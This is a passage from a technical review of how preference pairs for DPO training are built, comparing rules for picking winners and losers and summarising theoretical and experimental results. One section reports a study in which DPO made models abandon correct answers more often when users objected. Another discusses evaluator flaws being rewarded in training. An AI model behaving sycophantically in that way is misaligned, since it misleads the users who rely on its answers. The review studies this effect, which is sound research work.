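| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.54 | 1.80 |
| 0.80 | 1.34 | 2.46 | 1.96 |
| 0.90 | 3.87 | 3.16 | 2.00 |
| 0.95 | 6.30 | 3.31 | 2.00 |
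| 1.00 | 10.00 | 3.33 | 2.00 |

The ratio rises to N with a single winner (k = 1), but levels off near N/k with three (k = 3), so outputs in the top tenth of the distribution all have nearly the same ratio. Between q = 0.9 and q = 1, the ratio grows by a factor of 2.58 for k = 1 and only 1.06 for k = 3.

The exponent 1/beta magnifies the contrast. At beta = 0.1, the optimum for k = 1 multiplies the reference model's probability ratio between the very best output and one at q = 0.9 by about 13,000. For k = 3, the factor is 1.7.

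If the base distribution is also the reference model, the optimum for k = 1 is the distribution a developer would get by sampling 1 + (N − 1)/beta outputs from the reference model and keeping the best. With N = 10 and beta = 0.1, that means keeping the best of 91, so about 60% of the policy's outputs would fall in the top 1% of the reference model's outputs. For k = 3, only 9% would, although 77% would still fall in the top 10%.

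No ordinary run gets this far, but the two rules still push the model in different directions. With one winner, the loss keeps rewarding small improvements in score among the top outputs, where a reward model's errors are most likely to decide the ranking. With three winners, the loss moves probability away from lower-scoring outputs and leaves good outputs in roughly the proportions they had in the reference model. That should preserve the variety among good outputs but not add to it. Measurements are needed to tell whether trained models behave this way.

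The plateau begins at around q = 1 − k/N, where N is the pool size. If a developer keeps k = 3 but enlarges the pool to 64, the plateau covers only the top few per cent, and the ratio grows 24-fold between q = 0.9 and q = 1.

The plateau also depends on drawing the losers at random. If they come from the bottom three of a separate pool of ten, good outputs almost never lose, and the denominator shrinks towards zero as q rises. For top-3 versus bottom-3, the ratio is 1 at q = 0.5, about 108 at q = 0.7 and about 316,000 at q = 0.9, and it has no upper limit. Having several winners is therefore not enough to flatten the target. However, an output at q = 0.9 would land in the bottom three of a pool only about three times in a million. A dataset of ordinary size would contain almost no such cases, so such extreme ratios are a poor guide to what a model learns from it.

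### When both outputs come from one pool

Most developers take both outputs from the same scored pool instead of drawing a fresh loser, and Pukdee and colleagues show that the loss then has no finite optimum. Under best-versus-random and best-versus-worst, whenever two outputs appear as a pair in the data, the one with the higher score wins. Its odds of winning are therefore infinite, and training can always lower the loss by widening the margin. The same holds for top-k versus random if the losers come from outside the top k.

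A loss with no finite optimum also doesn't determine how probable the winner should be. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives the example of a policy that assigns a probability of 0.1 to the winner and 0 to the loser, with the remaining 0.9 on any other responses. Its DPO loss for that pair is as low as that of a policy that always produces the winner.

A freshly sampled loser sometimes scores higher than the winner. If the winner is the best of ten samples, the chance of this is 1 in 11. If the developer leaves the labels as drawn, these reversed pairs limit how far the loss aims to raise the winner. Taking the loser from the winner's own pool removes these pairs and the limit.

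As the pool grows, reversed pairs become rarer and the two ways of drawing losers become more alike. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, if the learned rewards are bounded, the solution for best-versus-random approaches the one for independent losers. The average squared difference between their margins is at most a constant divided by N − 1. For best-versus-worst, the difference from the matching independent case shrinks exponentially. The independent targets are therefore a reasonable guide for large pools, but it is unclear whether they are for the pool sizes developers use. The exponential rate depends on the chance that a single sample is the best or worst possible output. That chance is tiny for long texts, so the guarantee may be too weak to be useful at N = 10. They list small pools as an open problem.

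The earlier discussion of drawing losers from the whole pool treated reversed labels as errors, which they are when the goal is to teach the evaluator's ranking. But reversed labels also make the target among the best outputs finite again. Suppose N = 10 and k = 3, the loser can be any output except the winner, and the program keeps the labels as drawn. By the same kind of calculation as above, the very best output then beats one at q = 0.9 with odds of 1.23 to 1. At beta = 0.1, those odds become a factor of about 8, compared with 1.7 for a fresh loser and no limit for losers from outside the top k.

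Another option is to change the loss to Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses win rates instead of log-odds. Chen and colleagues explain that its optimum multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by the exponential of a constant times that output's average win rate against the sampled outputs. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the target stays finite even when the better output always wins. With an exact evaluator and both outputs drawn at random, the win rate is the score quantile q.

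Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the preferences, sampling more heavily from highly ranked outputs makes the IPO optimum more concentrated. One setting that meets these conditions has a few good outputs, moderately far apart in quality, and a long tail of bad ones. The good outputs nearly always beat the bad ones, so comparisons with other good outputs distinguish between them much better than comparisons with the tail do. The theorem covers pairs in which both outputs come from the same distribution, so it does not apply directly to top-k versus random, but it suggests that better losers may sharpen the policy's preferences among good outputs.

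### Wider margins and a thinner web of comparisons

A target is useful only if a model can learn it from a finite number of pairs. In their first paper, Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties of the data that govern how quickly a reward model learns. One is the margin, the difference between the target rewards of two outputs. When the margin is wide, the learned rewards can be fairly inaccurate and still rank the two outputs correctly. The other is connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons link the outputs to one another.

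Their second paper works out both for pairs built around the best of N, using independent losers. When the loser is a random sample, the target reward is the log of the best-of-N density over the base density. When the loser is the worst of a separate N, the worst-of-N density replaces the base density. Both targets rank all outputs in the same order as the true reward, but they space them differently. If no single output has much probability, the margin between outputs at quantiles q and q′ is

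$$(N-1)\log\frac{q}{q'} \quad \text{for random losers}$$

$$(N-1)\left[\log\frac{q}{q'} + \log\frac{1-q'}{1-q}\right] \quad \text{for worst-of-}N\text{ losers}$$

For outputs at 0.9 and 0.5 with random losers, the margin is 1.8 at N = 4 and 5.3 at N = 10. With worst-of-N losers, it is 6.6 at N = 4 and 19.8 at N = 10. For large pools, margins grow in proportion to N − 1 under both rules.

In these formulas, the margin also depends on how much of the base distribution lies between two outputs, which Pukdee and colleagues call the between mass. A developer can widen the margin between harmful and acceptable answers, for example, by sampling more outputs whose quality falls between the two.

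The argument against large pools is based on connectivity. For any two candidate reward functions, we can measure how much their margins disagree on the training comparisons and on the comparisons that matter at test time. Connectivity is the smallest possible ratio of the training disagreement to the test disagreement. It is zero if two functions agree on all the training comparisons but disagree on the test comparisons, in which case no amount of such training data can show which function is right.

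The comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each output and a line between any two outputs that are compared. At N = 2 with random losers, every pair of points is connected. As N grows, the winner is nearly always the best output overall, and the graph approaches a star with that output at the centre. Two middling outputs then have no line between them, so the model can learn their order only from how each compares with the best. With worst-of-N losers, the graph shrinks to a single line between the best and worst outputs as N grows, and the other outputs are no longer compared.

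The star is a milder problem than the single line because every output is still connected to the centre. The proofs only partly reflect this. For random losers, the guaranteed minimum connectivity falls exponentially with N, but the upper bound includes a term that does not shrink, so connectivity may level off in practice.

For random losers, Pukdee and colleagues combine the two effects into a lower bound on the share of test pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. For any threshold t above zero,

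$$\text{accuracy} \ge P\left(\left|\log\frac{q}{q'}\right| \ge t + \frac{M}{N}\right) - \frac{D \, C(n)}{N^2\, t^2\, \lambda}$$

The first term is the share of test pairs whose quantiles are far enough apart. In the second, C(n) measures estimation error and falls as the number of training pairs n rises, λ is the connectivity, and M and D are constants. A larger N helps through the N² and hurts by lowering λ. Wider margins are worth having when training pairs are scarce, because C(n) is large, but a larger pool adds little when pairs are plentiful and the second term is already small.

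Kim and colleagues find a related trade-off for policies in a toy model where each response is a single number. Each pair contains the best of K samples and one independent sample. When the policy is far from the right answer, these pairs give stronger gradients and a more sharply curved loss than two ordinary samples, and both help training. Close to the right answer, the bound on the gradient is still larger, but the curvature falls below that of ordinary sampling. A large K may therefore help more early in training than late.

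### Results for reward models

Pukdee and colleagues first tested the trade-off on synthetic data. They created 16 items, defined the true reward with a small neural network, and trained a network of the same design on best-of-N winners paired with independent random losers. They tested it on comparisons drawn evenly from all the items. With few pairs, larger pools gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 matched or beat every larger pool. At 131,072 pairs it led N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points, so in this setting more data did not make up for the harm done by a large pool.

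A more realistic test used prompts from UltraFeedback and responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, determined which response was better, and a new reward model was trained on the resulting pairs. Larger pools again helped when pairs were few. The new model reached the same accuracy with 2,048 pairs at N = 16 as with 8,192 pairs at N = 2. The smaller pool required four times as many labelled pairs but half as many generated responses, 16,384 instead of 32,768.

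With plenty of data, small pools caught up with large ones but did not overtake them, so the harm from large pools did not reappear. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity mattered less because the test pairs did not cover all outputs evenly. The reward model's design may also have contributed. It was a single linear layer on a frozen language model, which leaves fewer ways to fit the training comparisons and still be wrong about others.

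Best-versus-worst pairs produced a more accurate reward model than best-versus-random pairs when there were few pairs, and the two were about equal when there were many. This fits the theory, since worst-of-N losers give wider margins and margins matter most with little data. Responses from Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B showed the same broad pattern, with more noise when there were few pairs.

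The final experiments changed the base distribution instead of N. Using pools of four responses and 512 pairs, the team made responses in a chosen score band more or less common before pairing the best response with a random other. On safety data, adding low-scoring responses improved the reward model's accuracy, and adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy rose when medium-scoring responses were rarer and fell when high-scoring ones were more common. On UltraFeedback, adding responses in the middle and upper range lowered accuracy. The safety result matches the prediction about between mass most clearly. The GSM8K result needs more interpretation because, under the theory, near-correct answers should be plentiful. The team's explanation is that the model's responses already scored higher than the wrong answers in the test.

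These experiments measure how well a reward model ranks pairs of outputs, and Pukdee and colleagues leave the effect on policies open. Reward models and policies may differ most in the middle of the ranking. A reward model has to order any two outputs it might meet, including mediocre ones, but a policy mainly has to produce good outputs, and it can do that without knowing which of two mediocre answers is better. A star-shaped set of comparisons might therefore harm a policy less than it harms a reward model.

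## Choosing the winner: the single best or several good samples

If Pan and colleagues are right that the winner's quality matters more than the loser's, a developer should normally pick the single best output as the winner, because each step down the ranking would make training less effective.

### Changing one half of the pair at a time

Pan and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. For each prompt, they collected five responses from existing datasets and other models and used a reward model to sort them into five tiers, labelled best, high, medium, low and worst. They either kept the best response as the winner and varied the loser, or kept the worst as the loser and varied the winner. The table shows the results for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, with gaps calculated from each tier's average score. Before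 preference training, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%.

| Winner | Loser | Mean score gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 2.29 | 33.6% |
| Best | Medium | 3.25 | 34.2% |
| Best | Low | 3.97 | 34.5% |
| Best | Worst | 7.61 | 36.5% |
| High | Worst | 5.32 | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 4.36 | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 3.64 | 25.8% |

Varying the winner changed the win rate by 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 for varying the loser. A better winner also widens the score gap, but the gap alone can't explain the result. Best-over-high pairs have the narrowest gap in the table, yet they did better than high-over-worst pairs, whose gap is more than twice as wide.

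In a further experiment, Pan and colleagues separated the effects of the winners' scores and the gap more carefully. With the gap held near 3.5, raising the winners' average score from −5.15 to −2.98 added 8.7 points to the win rate. With gaps near 1.4, a similar improvement in the winners added 7.1 points. When they kept the winners the same and changed only the losers, widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8.

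The advantage of better winners is less consistent outside AlpacaEval. The team also tested general knowledge, instruction following, truthfulness and school mathematics. On UltraFeedback, moving the winner from the lowest to the highest tier raised the average of these four scores by 2.9 points, and moving the loser from the highest to the lowest tier raised it by 2.2. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, better winners raised the average by 2.4 points and worse losers by 0.3.

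These experiments probably overstate how much a larger k hurts. The responses came from sources other than the policy, so a better winner could contain things the policy rarely produces. In a pool sampled from the policy, the best and third-best outputs are likely to be much closer in quality.

### When DPO amounts to imitation

Pan and colleagues also prove that, in one setting, DPO is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the winners. The winners come from a fixed source, and the policy generates a fresh loser at each step. For small beta, the gradient is then approximately

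$$\nabla L \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y_w|x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

The first term inside the brackets is the supervised loss on the winners, and the second keeps the policy near the reference model. The losers almost drop out of the expression. While model margins are small, every pair has a weight of about one half, so training pushes down all the losers about equally. These pushes cancel on average because the losers are the policy's own samples and probabilities must sum to one. Only the small differences in weight between pairs remain, and they produce the KL term and a small correction to the first term.

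To test the theorem, the team compared this form of DPO with continued supervised fine-tuning on the same winners. The win rates on UltraFeedback were 37.6% for DPO and 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning, and on Open Assistant 2, 19.0% and 18.7%. The other benchmarks differed by less than a point. These results agree well with the theorem, although the two methods used different learning rates.

The equivalence depends on where the losers come from. When the team used the worst responses in the UltraFeedback data as losers instead of fresh random samples from the model, the win rate was slightly lower, at 36.5%, but truthfulness rose from 58.0 to 62.2 and instruction following from 74.5 to 77.4.

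A similar calculation applies to top-k versus random pairing, although Pan and colleagues do not give it. Suppose the policy has just generated a pool of N outputs and the losers come from outside the top k. Before the first update every pair has the same weight, and the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero over the whole pool. The average gradient for the losers must therefore be −k/(N − k) times the average for the winners. Subtracting one from the other gives

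$$\mathbb{E}[g_w - g_l] = \frac{N}{N-k}\,\mathbb{E}[g_w]$$

where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the winner's and loser's log-probabilities. With N = 10 and k = 3, the first step points in the same direction, on average, as supervised training on the top three outputs, and is 43% larger than the winners alone would produce. The match weakens as the policy moves away from the samples in the dataset. Best-versus-worst pairing has no such equivalence, because the worst outputs are not a random sample of the rest.

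### Weak winners that still help

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training a policy with DPO on winners worse than its own outputs need not make it worse, as it would if DPO always worked like imitation. They hypothesize that the difference in quality between two responses can improve a model even when both are weak by the model's standards.

Their simplest experiment counted bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B normally averaged 5.9 per response, and supervised training on responses with three headings reduced that to 4.4. But when the team used DPO to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two, the average rose to 81.1, far above the winners' three, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it almost unchanged at 6.1,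 so the model had learned the direction of the difference between winners and losers.

The same thing happened with general ability. The team started from the Tülu 3 model that Pan and colleagues used, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. They took the winners from Qwen 2.5 3B, a model of about equal strength (57.5), and the losers from the weaker 1.5B version. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, built with much stronger models and GPT-4o as judge, gave 63.0. Even winners from the 1.5B model, which averaged 45.8, raised the score to 59.3 when paired with losers from a 0.5B model.

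Geng and colleagues give a proof for a much simpler model, a logistic regression classifier that learns from two imperfect teachers. Training moves the student towards the better teacher's parameters and away from the worse teacher's. Subtracting the worse teacher's parameters from the better teacher's leaves a component that points towards the correct answer. In high dimensions, the errors that remain are usually almost unrelated to the student's own, so they do little harm if training stops in time. For example, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% would improve a student that is 80% accurate.

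*Olmo 3* (2025) has since used the method at scale. It reports that further supervised training on reasoning from Qwen3 32B made the Olmo model worse, but that pairing the same kind of responses with losers from Qwen3 0.6B made them useful again. In the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the DPO stage raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 66.2 to 70.7 and on a coding benchmark from 75.8 to 81.9. One measure of instruction following fell from 83.9 to 80.6. Because the winners came from a strong model, these results show the value of contrast rather than of weak winners.

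Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, took losers from one weak model and winners from increasingly capable models. All the training problems were mathematical, yet the trained model's mathematics scores hardly changed, while its science and coding scores improved steadily. In a separate test, every combination of right and wrong answers raised the average mathematics score, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. Even pairs with a wrong winner and a correct loser helped, so at least some of the gain did not come from learning which answer was correct.

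Taking every winner from one model and every loser from another can teach the policy to copy the winning model's habits. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) calculate how well a single irrelevant feature, such as bold text, predicts the label. If the winning model uses the feature with probability p and the losing model with probability q, the accuracy is 1/2 + |p − q|/2. A feature that appears in 80% of winners and 30% of losers predicts the winner 75% of the time, and collecting more data does not lower that figure.

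In their experiments, such pairs lowered the average score of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model by 0.14 points, while judged responses from many models raised it by 4.80. Using nine models without a judge helped three of the four policies they tested, but the judged data worked much better. This conflicts with the strong results of Geng and colleagues, and the cause isn't clear. The two teams used different policies, generators and training settings.

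Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a more serious side effect, which is that DPO can make a model more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objects. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during the DPO stage, although the data contained no obvious examples of it. Qwen3 32B, which wrote many of the winners, abandoned correct answers about 22 times as often as the model that wrote the corresponding losers. Reversing the labels on those pairs brought the trained model's rate down to 0.6%. Supervised training on the winners alone raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did.

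Sampling the pool from one policy avoids this problem, because both outputs come from the same model. Any consistent difference between winners and losers then comes from the scoring and selection.

### Reconciling the two results

The two teams largely agree about the quality gap between winner and loser. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. If most gaps in Pan and colleagues' experiments were already past that point, worse losers would have added little, but this is hard to check because the teams used different scoring scales.

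The two studies disagree more about winners that are better than the policy's own responses. Geng and colleagues found that supervised training kept improving as the winners did, while the gains from DPO nearly stopped once the model that wrote the winners was as strong as the policy. Pan and colleagues saw no such limit. The benchmarks may partly explain the difference, since better winners helped most on AlpacaEval, which is only one of the eleven tests that Geng and colleagues averaged.

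The source of the losers probably explains more. When losers are fresh samples from the policy, their effects mostly cancel out and the policy imitates the winners, so the winners' quality matters directly. If they instead come from a weaker model, the difference between winners and losers can push the policy beyond both. This is also consistent with the density-ratio theorem, whose target exaggerates the differences between winners and losers when beta is small.

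A large size gap between the two source models does not guarantee an improvement. Geng and colleagues made the Tülu model worse by pairing winners from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with losers from the 32B or 14B versions. The probabilities of both winners and losers fell during training. The researchers suggest that DPO was teaching Tülu to avoid good behaviour, because even the losers were much better than Tülu's own outputs.

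Pairing a top-k winner with a random loser is closer to the imitation case, at least early in training. The winners are better than the policy's average because the evaluator selected them, and the losers are ordinary outputs. A smaller k should therefore help if the scores are accurate.

### Error in the highest score

The top output may owe its rank to an evaluator's mistake, and a larger pool offers more chances for this to happen.

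Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each score adds an independent normal error with the same standard deviation. In a pool of ten, the highest-scoring output has an average score of 2.18 but an average true quality of only 1.09, because half of its apparent advantage is error. The top three have an average score of 1.51 and an average true quality of 0.75. In a pool of 100, average true quality rises to 1.77 for the top output and 1.56 for the top three. This kind of error inflates the winners' scores, but it is not a reason to choose several winners instead of one, since the top-scoring output is still the best choice on average.

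Rare, large errors are different. Suppose the evaluator scores outputs exactly, except for the 1% that contain a flaw it mistakes for excellence. These outputs have an average quality of 0 but rank above all the others.

| Pool size | Flawed winners, k = 1 | Flawed winners, k = 3 | True quality, k = 1 | True quality, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 3% | 1.39 | 1.04 |
| 25 | 22% | 8% | 1.53 | 1.47 |
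| 100 | 63% | 33% | 0.92 | 1.53 |

With ten samples, taking only the best output is still clearly better than taking the top three. With 25, the two are nearly equal, and with 100, the top three are much better on average. When only the best output is taken, drawing more than about 25 samples makes the winners worse, even though their scores keep rising. Taking three helps because one flawed output can be only one of the three winners.

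The flaw matters more if it takes the same form across prompts. Curci and colleagues note that length, formatting and similarity to the judge's own writing are known to influence judges. With a pool of 100 and k = 1, the flaw would appear in 63% of winners but only about 1% of random losers, so DPO would strongly reward it. With k = 3, it would still appear in 33% of winners. A larger k reduces this problem, but a better evaluator or a smaller pool may help more.

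### Experiments that come close to testing k

No published language-model experiment seems to vary k while keeping the rule for losers fixed. The closest evidence comes from varying the rank of a single winner. In the UltraFeedback table, using the second-best response instead of the best as the winner, with the worst still as the loser, reduced the win rate from 36.5% to 30.9%. That is a large drop, but the responses came from several sources and the top two tiers were far apart in score.

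Xiao and colleagues used pools of 200 samples from the policy itself, which makes their test more relevant. With the loser fixed at two standard deviations below the mean, results improved as the winner's score rose, but in most cases the best winner was the output two standard deviations above the mean, not the maximum. If scores are normally distributed, four or five of the 200 outputs lie above that level, so this winner ranks about fifth. This suggests that choosing the very highest-scoring outputs from a large pool adds little, which may fit the idea that extreme scores contain more error. The result does not show whether several winners per prompt work better than one.

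The soft selection rule of Liu, Zhao and colleagues worked better than keeping only the best outputs. This is another hint about how to choose winners, but the rule filtered the outputs before pairing, so it changed the losers too.

A direct test would use the same pools and the same number of pairs for each value of k. It would also need to draw every loser from the same set, so that raising k changed only the winners. When comparing k = 1, 3 and 5, for example, all the losers could come from outside the top five. The test would need an evaluator that played no part in choosing the winners, since the original evaluator's errors would carry over into the results. Repeating the test with pools of 10 and 100 would show whether the best k grows with the pool, as the calculation with rare errors predicts.

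## Choosing the loser: worst, random or nearly as good

Once a pairing rule has picked a winner, any lower-scoring output in the pool can serve as the loser. Pan and colleagues found that the choice of loser made little difference, but they had only five responses per prompt, none sampled from the policy. The choice matters a great deal in large pools, which contain much more extreme outputs.

### Best-versus-worst in growing pools

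Xiao and colleagues used two chat models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, and two base models from the same families, which they first fine-tuned on example conversations. They sampled between 5 and 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt (400 in one check) and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM.

The table shows how best-versus-worst training affected Llama 3 8B Instruct, which started with a length-corrected win rate of 23.75% on AlpacaEval 2. The expected gaps assume normally distributed scores.

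| Samples per prompt | Expected score gap, in standard deviations | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 4.6 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 5.5 | 43.1% |
| 400 | 5.9 | 42.0% |

Twenty samples did slightly better than five, and larger pools did worse. As the pool grew, Mistral 7B Instruct improved slightly and then declined, the Mistral base model declined, and the Llama base model went up and down without a trend.

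In a larger pool, the best output is better and the worst is worse. To separate the two effects, the team picked seven responses from each pool of 200: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These give 21 possible pairs. The team trained four models on each kind of pair, and all 84 resulting policies beat the models they started from. The best pair usually had a winner two standard deviations above the mean and a loser two below. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving that loser up to one standard deviation above the mean cut the win rate from 48.18% to 34.63%.

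The check with 400 samples shows the effect of the loser's position most clearly.

| Loser's position | Win rate, winner = highest score | Win rate, winner = 2 s.d. above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 s.d. below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 s.d. below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| The mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 s.d. above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 s.d. above | 28.4% | – |

Xiao and colleagues emphasize the position two standard deviations below the mean, but the results look fairly flat from there up to the mean. With the highest-scoring winner, the three losers in that range differ by less than a point, which is too little to measure on a benchmark of 805 questions. With the slightly weaker winner, they differ more clearly, by about four points. An average output makes a good loser. The large drops come at the two extremes, where using the very worst output as the loser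 lowers the score about as much as using one well above average.

It is not obvious why the very worst output makes such a poor loser. If scores were normally distributed, the lowest of 200 would lie about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, not far past the best position for the loser, yet using it lowered performance by five points. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. They also argue mathematically that the term log σ(score gap) flattens out as pools grow, leaving little to learn. But the standard DPO loss does not contain the score gap, so the argument works only if pairs with wide score gaps quickly develop wide model margins too. The loss curves suggest that they did here.

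Another possible reason is that real scores have a long lower tail. The worst of several hundred outputs may be cut off, in the wrong language or stuck in a loop, and a policy that almost never produces such outputs learns little from being trained to avoid them.

### The worst of five

Xiao and colleagues propose using the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the loser and the highest-scoring of all n samples as the winner. A larger pool then improves the winner without making the loser more extreme. Win rates rose for all four models as n increased from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct after 100. With a second reward model, Skywork, win rates rose similarly and then levelled off.

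The team describes the worst of five outputs as a stand-in for one that scores two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, it is a poor stand-in, because the worst of five averages only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean and falls two or more below in only about 11% of draws. Choosing the worst of five probably works because the loser's exact position matters little within the plateau.

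The gain is also modest given how many more samples it requires. When the winner was the highest-scoring of 400 samples, the best result was 49.1%. With five samples, the team's own run reached 45.2%, while Meng, Xia and Chen had reported 48.2% for a five-sample version of the same recipe.

Xiao and colleagues did not test a random loser. Weighting their win rates for the highest-scoring winner by how often a random output would fall near each position gives an estimate of about 45.5%. That is better than using the worst output as the loser, but not as good as using one from the plateau. The estimate is only a rough guide, because win rates do not really average in this way. It is lower than the plateau because 31% of random losers score more than half a standard deviation above the mean.

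### Reading the RS-DPO tables

In 2024, Khaki and colleagues compared random losers with worst ones. They say a random loser is sometimes a high-quality response, which makes optimization "challenging and noisy", but Pan and colleagues cite the same experiments as evidence that the two rules perform similarly.

The experiments used one set of prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and another from WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers. AlpacaEval here is an older version with 300 questions. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, which GPT-4 rates from 1 to 10.

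| Prompts | Benchmark | Before DPO | Best-versus-random | Best-versus-worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AlpacaEval | 60.2% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| WebGPT | AlpacaEval | 60.2% | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Anthropic | MT-Bench | 5.12 | 5.07 | 5.34 |
| WebGPT | MT-Bench | 5.12 | 5.04 | 5.24 |

Pan and colleagues are right about AlpacaEval. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2.6 points, the differences between the two rules are 2.5 and −0.7, and both rules clearly improved on the starting model. The only evidence against random losers comes from MT-Bench. Best-versus-worst scored higher there with both sets of prompts and on both turns of the conversation, while random losers left the model scoring slightly below the starting model. But the leads are small, at 0.27 and 0.20, and are reported without standard errors. Changing one threshold in the team's own method moved the same score by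 up to 0.18.

Using the worst response as the loser seems to have given a small advantage, which appeared on only one of the two benchmarks. The explanation about noise may be correct, but the team did not check whether the pairs with good losers caused the trouble.

This result is compatible with the later one from Xiao and colleagues. The pools here had sixteen responses, and the worst of sixteen lies on average 1.77 standard deviations below the mean, close to the position that worked best for the loser in their larger study. In a pool of 200 or 400, where the worst output is a poor choice of loser, a random one might well work better.

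### What random losers cover and what they cost

The main argument for random losers is that they train the policy against its typical mistakes. Suppose a policy gives a vague answer 30% of the time and a nonsensical one 2% of the time, and that nonsense always gets the lowest score. The worst of 64 outputs is nonsense 73% of the time, so most best-versus-worst pairs target a failure that is already rare. With random losers, about 30% of pairs have a vague loser and 2% a nonsensical one.

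Choosing the loser at random saves a round of judging and makes one kind of error less likely. If an evaluator badly underrates 1% of good outputs, perhaps because it cannot parse their format, the lowest-scoring output in a pool of 100 will be one of them 63% of the time, compared with about 1% for a random loser. Pairing the highest-scoring output with the lowest-scoring one allows the evaluator's errors to affect the choice of both winner and loser.

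Some evidence suggests that losers sampled from the policy are useful whatever their rank. Pan and colleagues mixed such losers into their existing data. With good winners, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger change than they got by varying the loser across all the quality tiers. A 20% share did no better, and truthfulness fell by about two points with either share. Because these losers varied in quality, the test is better evidence for sampling losers from the policy than for choosing them at random.

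Choosing a loser closer in quality to the winner produces more near ties and wrong labels. If, as before, half the variance in the scores is error, the labelled loser in the regular pool of ten is the better output in 1.5% of best-versus-worst pairs, 14% of best-versus-random pairs, 17% of top-3-versus-random pairs and 35% of best-versus-second-best pairs. Most of the mislabelled pairs are close in quality, and independent errors partly cancel across a dataset, so the main harm is a weaker signal. An evaluator that makes the same mistake on many prompts can do more damage.

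Random losers also work poorly for failures that are rare but serious. If the 2% of outputs in the example contained dangerous instructions instead of nonsense, a developer would want many more than 2% of pairs to include such outputs.

A developer can compromise between these extremes by changing the number of outputs in the worst-of-five rule. If the loser is the lowest-scoring of m random outputs, m = 1 gives a random loser and larger values tend to give worse ones. With symmetric scores, the loser scores above the policy's average half the time at m = 1, a quarter of the time at m = 2 and 3% of the time at m = 5. Even m = 2 therefore removes many near ties while keeping the losers fairly typical.

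### When the loser resembles the winner

Training a model to give the loser a lower probability can also lower the winner's probability. Razin and colleagues trace this effect, known as likelihood displacement, to how a language model represents words.

A model picks its next word by computing a vector from the text so far and comparing it with a stored vector for each word. A DPO step on a one-word pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the winner's word vector minus the loser's, so whatever the two word vectors have in common cancels.

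In a made-up example, "No" has the vector (1, 0), "Never" has (1, 1) and "Yes" has (−1, −1), with the first number standing for negation. "No" minus "Never" is (0, −1), so the step has no negation component. It leaves the score for "No" unchanged, lowers the score for "Never" and raises the score for "Yes". If the three words start at 85%, 5% and 10%, a step of size 3 takes "No" down to 30% and "Yes" up to 70%. The loss still falls, because the odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 17 to 1 to about 340 to 1.

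For longer texts, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure from the model's internal vectors, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If H_w is the sum of the vectors that the model computes at each position in the winner, and H_l the same for the loser, then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different levels of CHES. The winners' log-probabilities fell more in sets with higher similarity and rose in the least similar sets. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other did not predict displacement. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adopts an explanation from earlier work, that tokens shared by winner and loser receive conflicting gradients. The edit result complicates that explanation. Shared wording may contribute,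 but similarity between the model's internal representations of the two texts seems to matter more.

Length also affects the CHES score. The internal vectors of different responses mostly point in similar directions, so a long loser adds many positive terms to the score, and in high-scoring pairs the loser is often longer than the winner. *Holistic Capability Preservation* (2025), a paper on a compact reasoning model, describes a rule that favours longer outputs as losers. Such a rule may discourage wordiness, but judging by CHES, it also makes displacement more likely.

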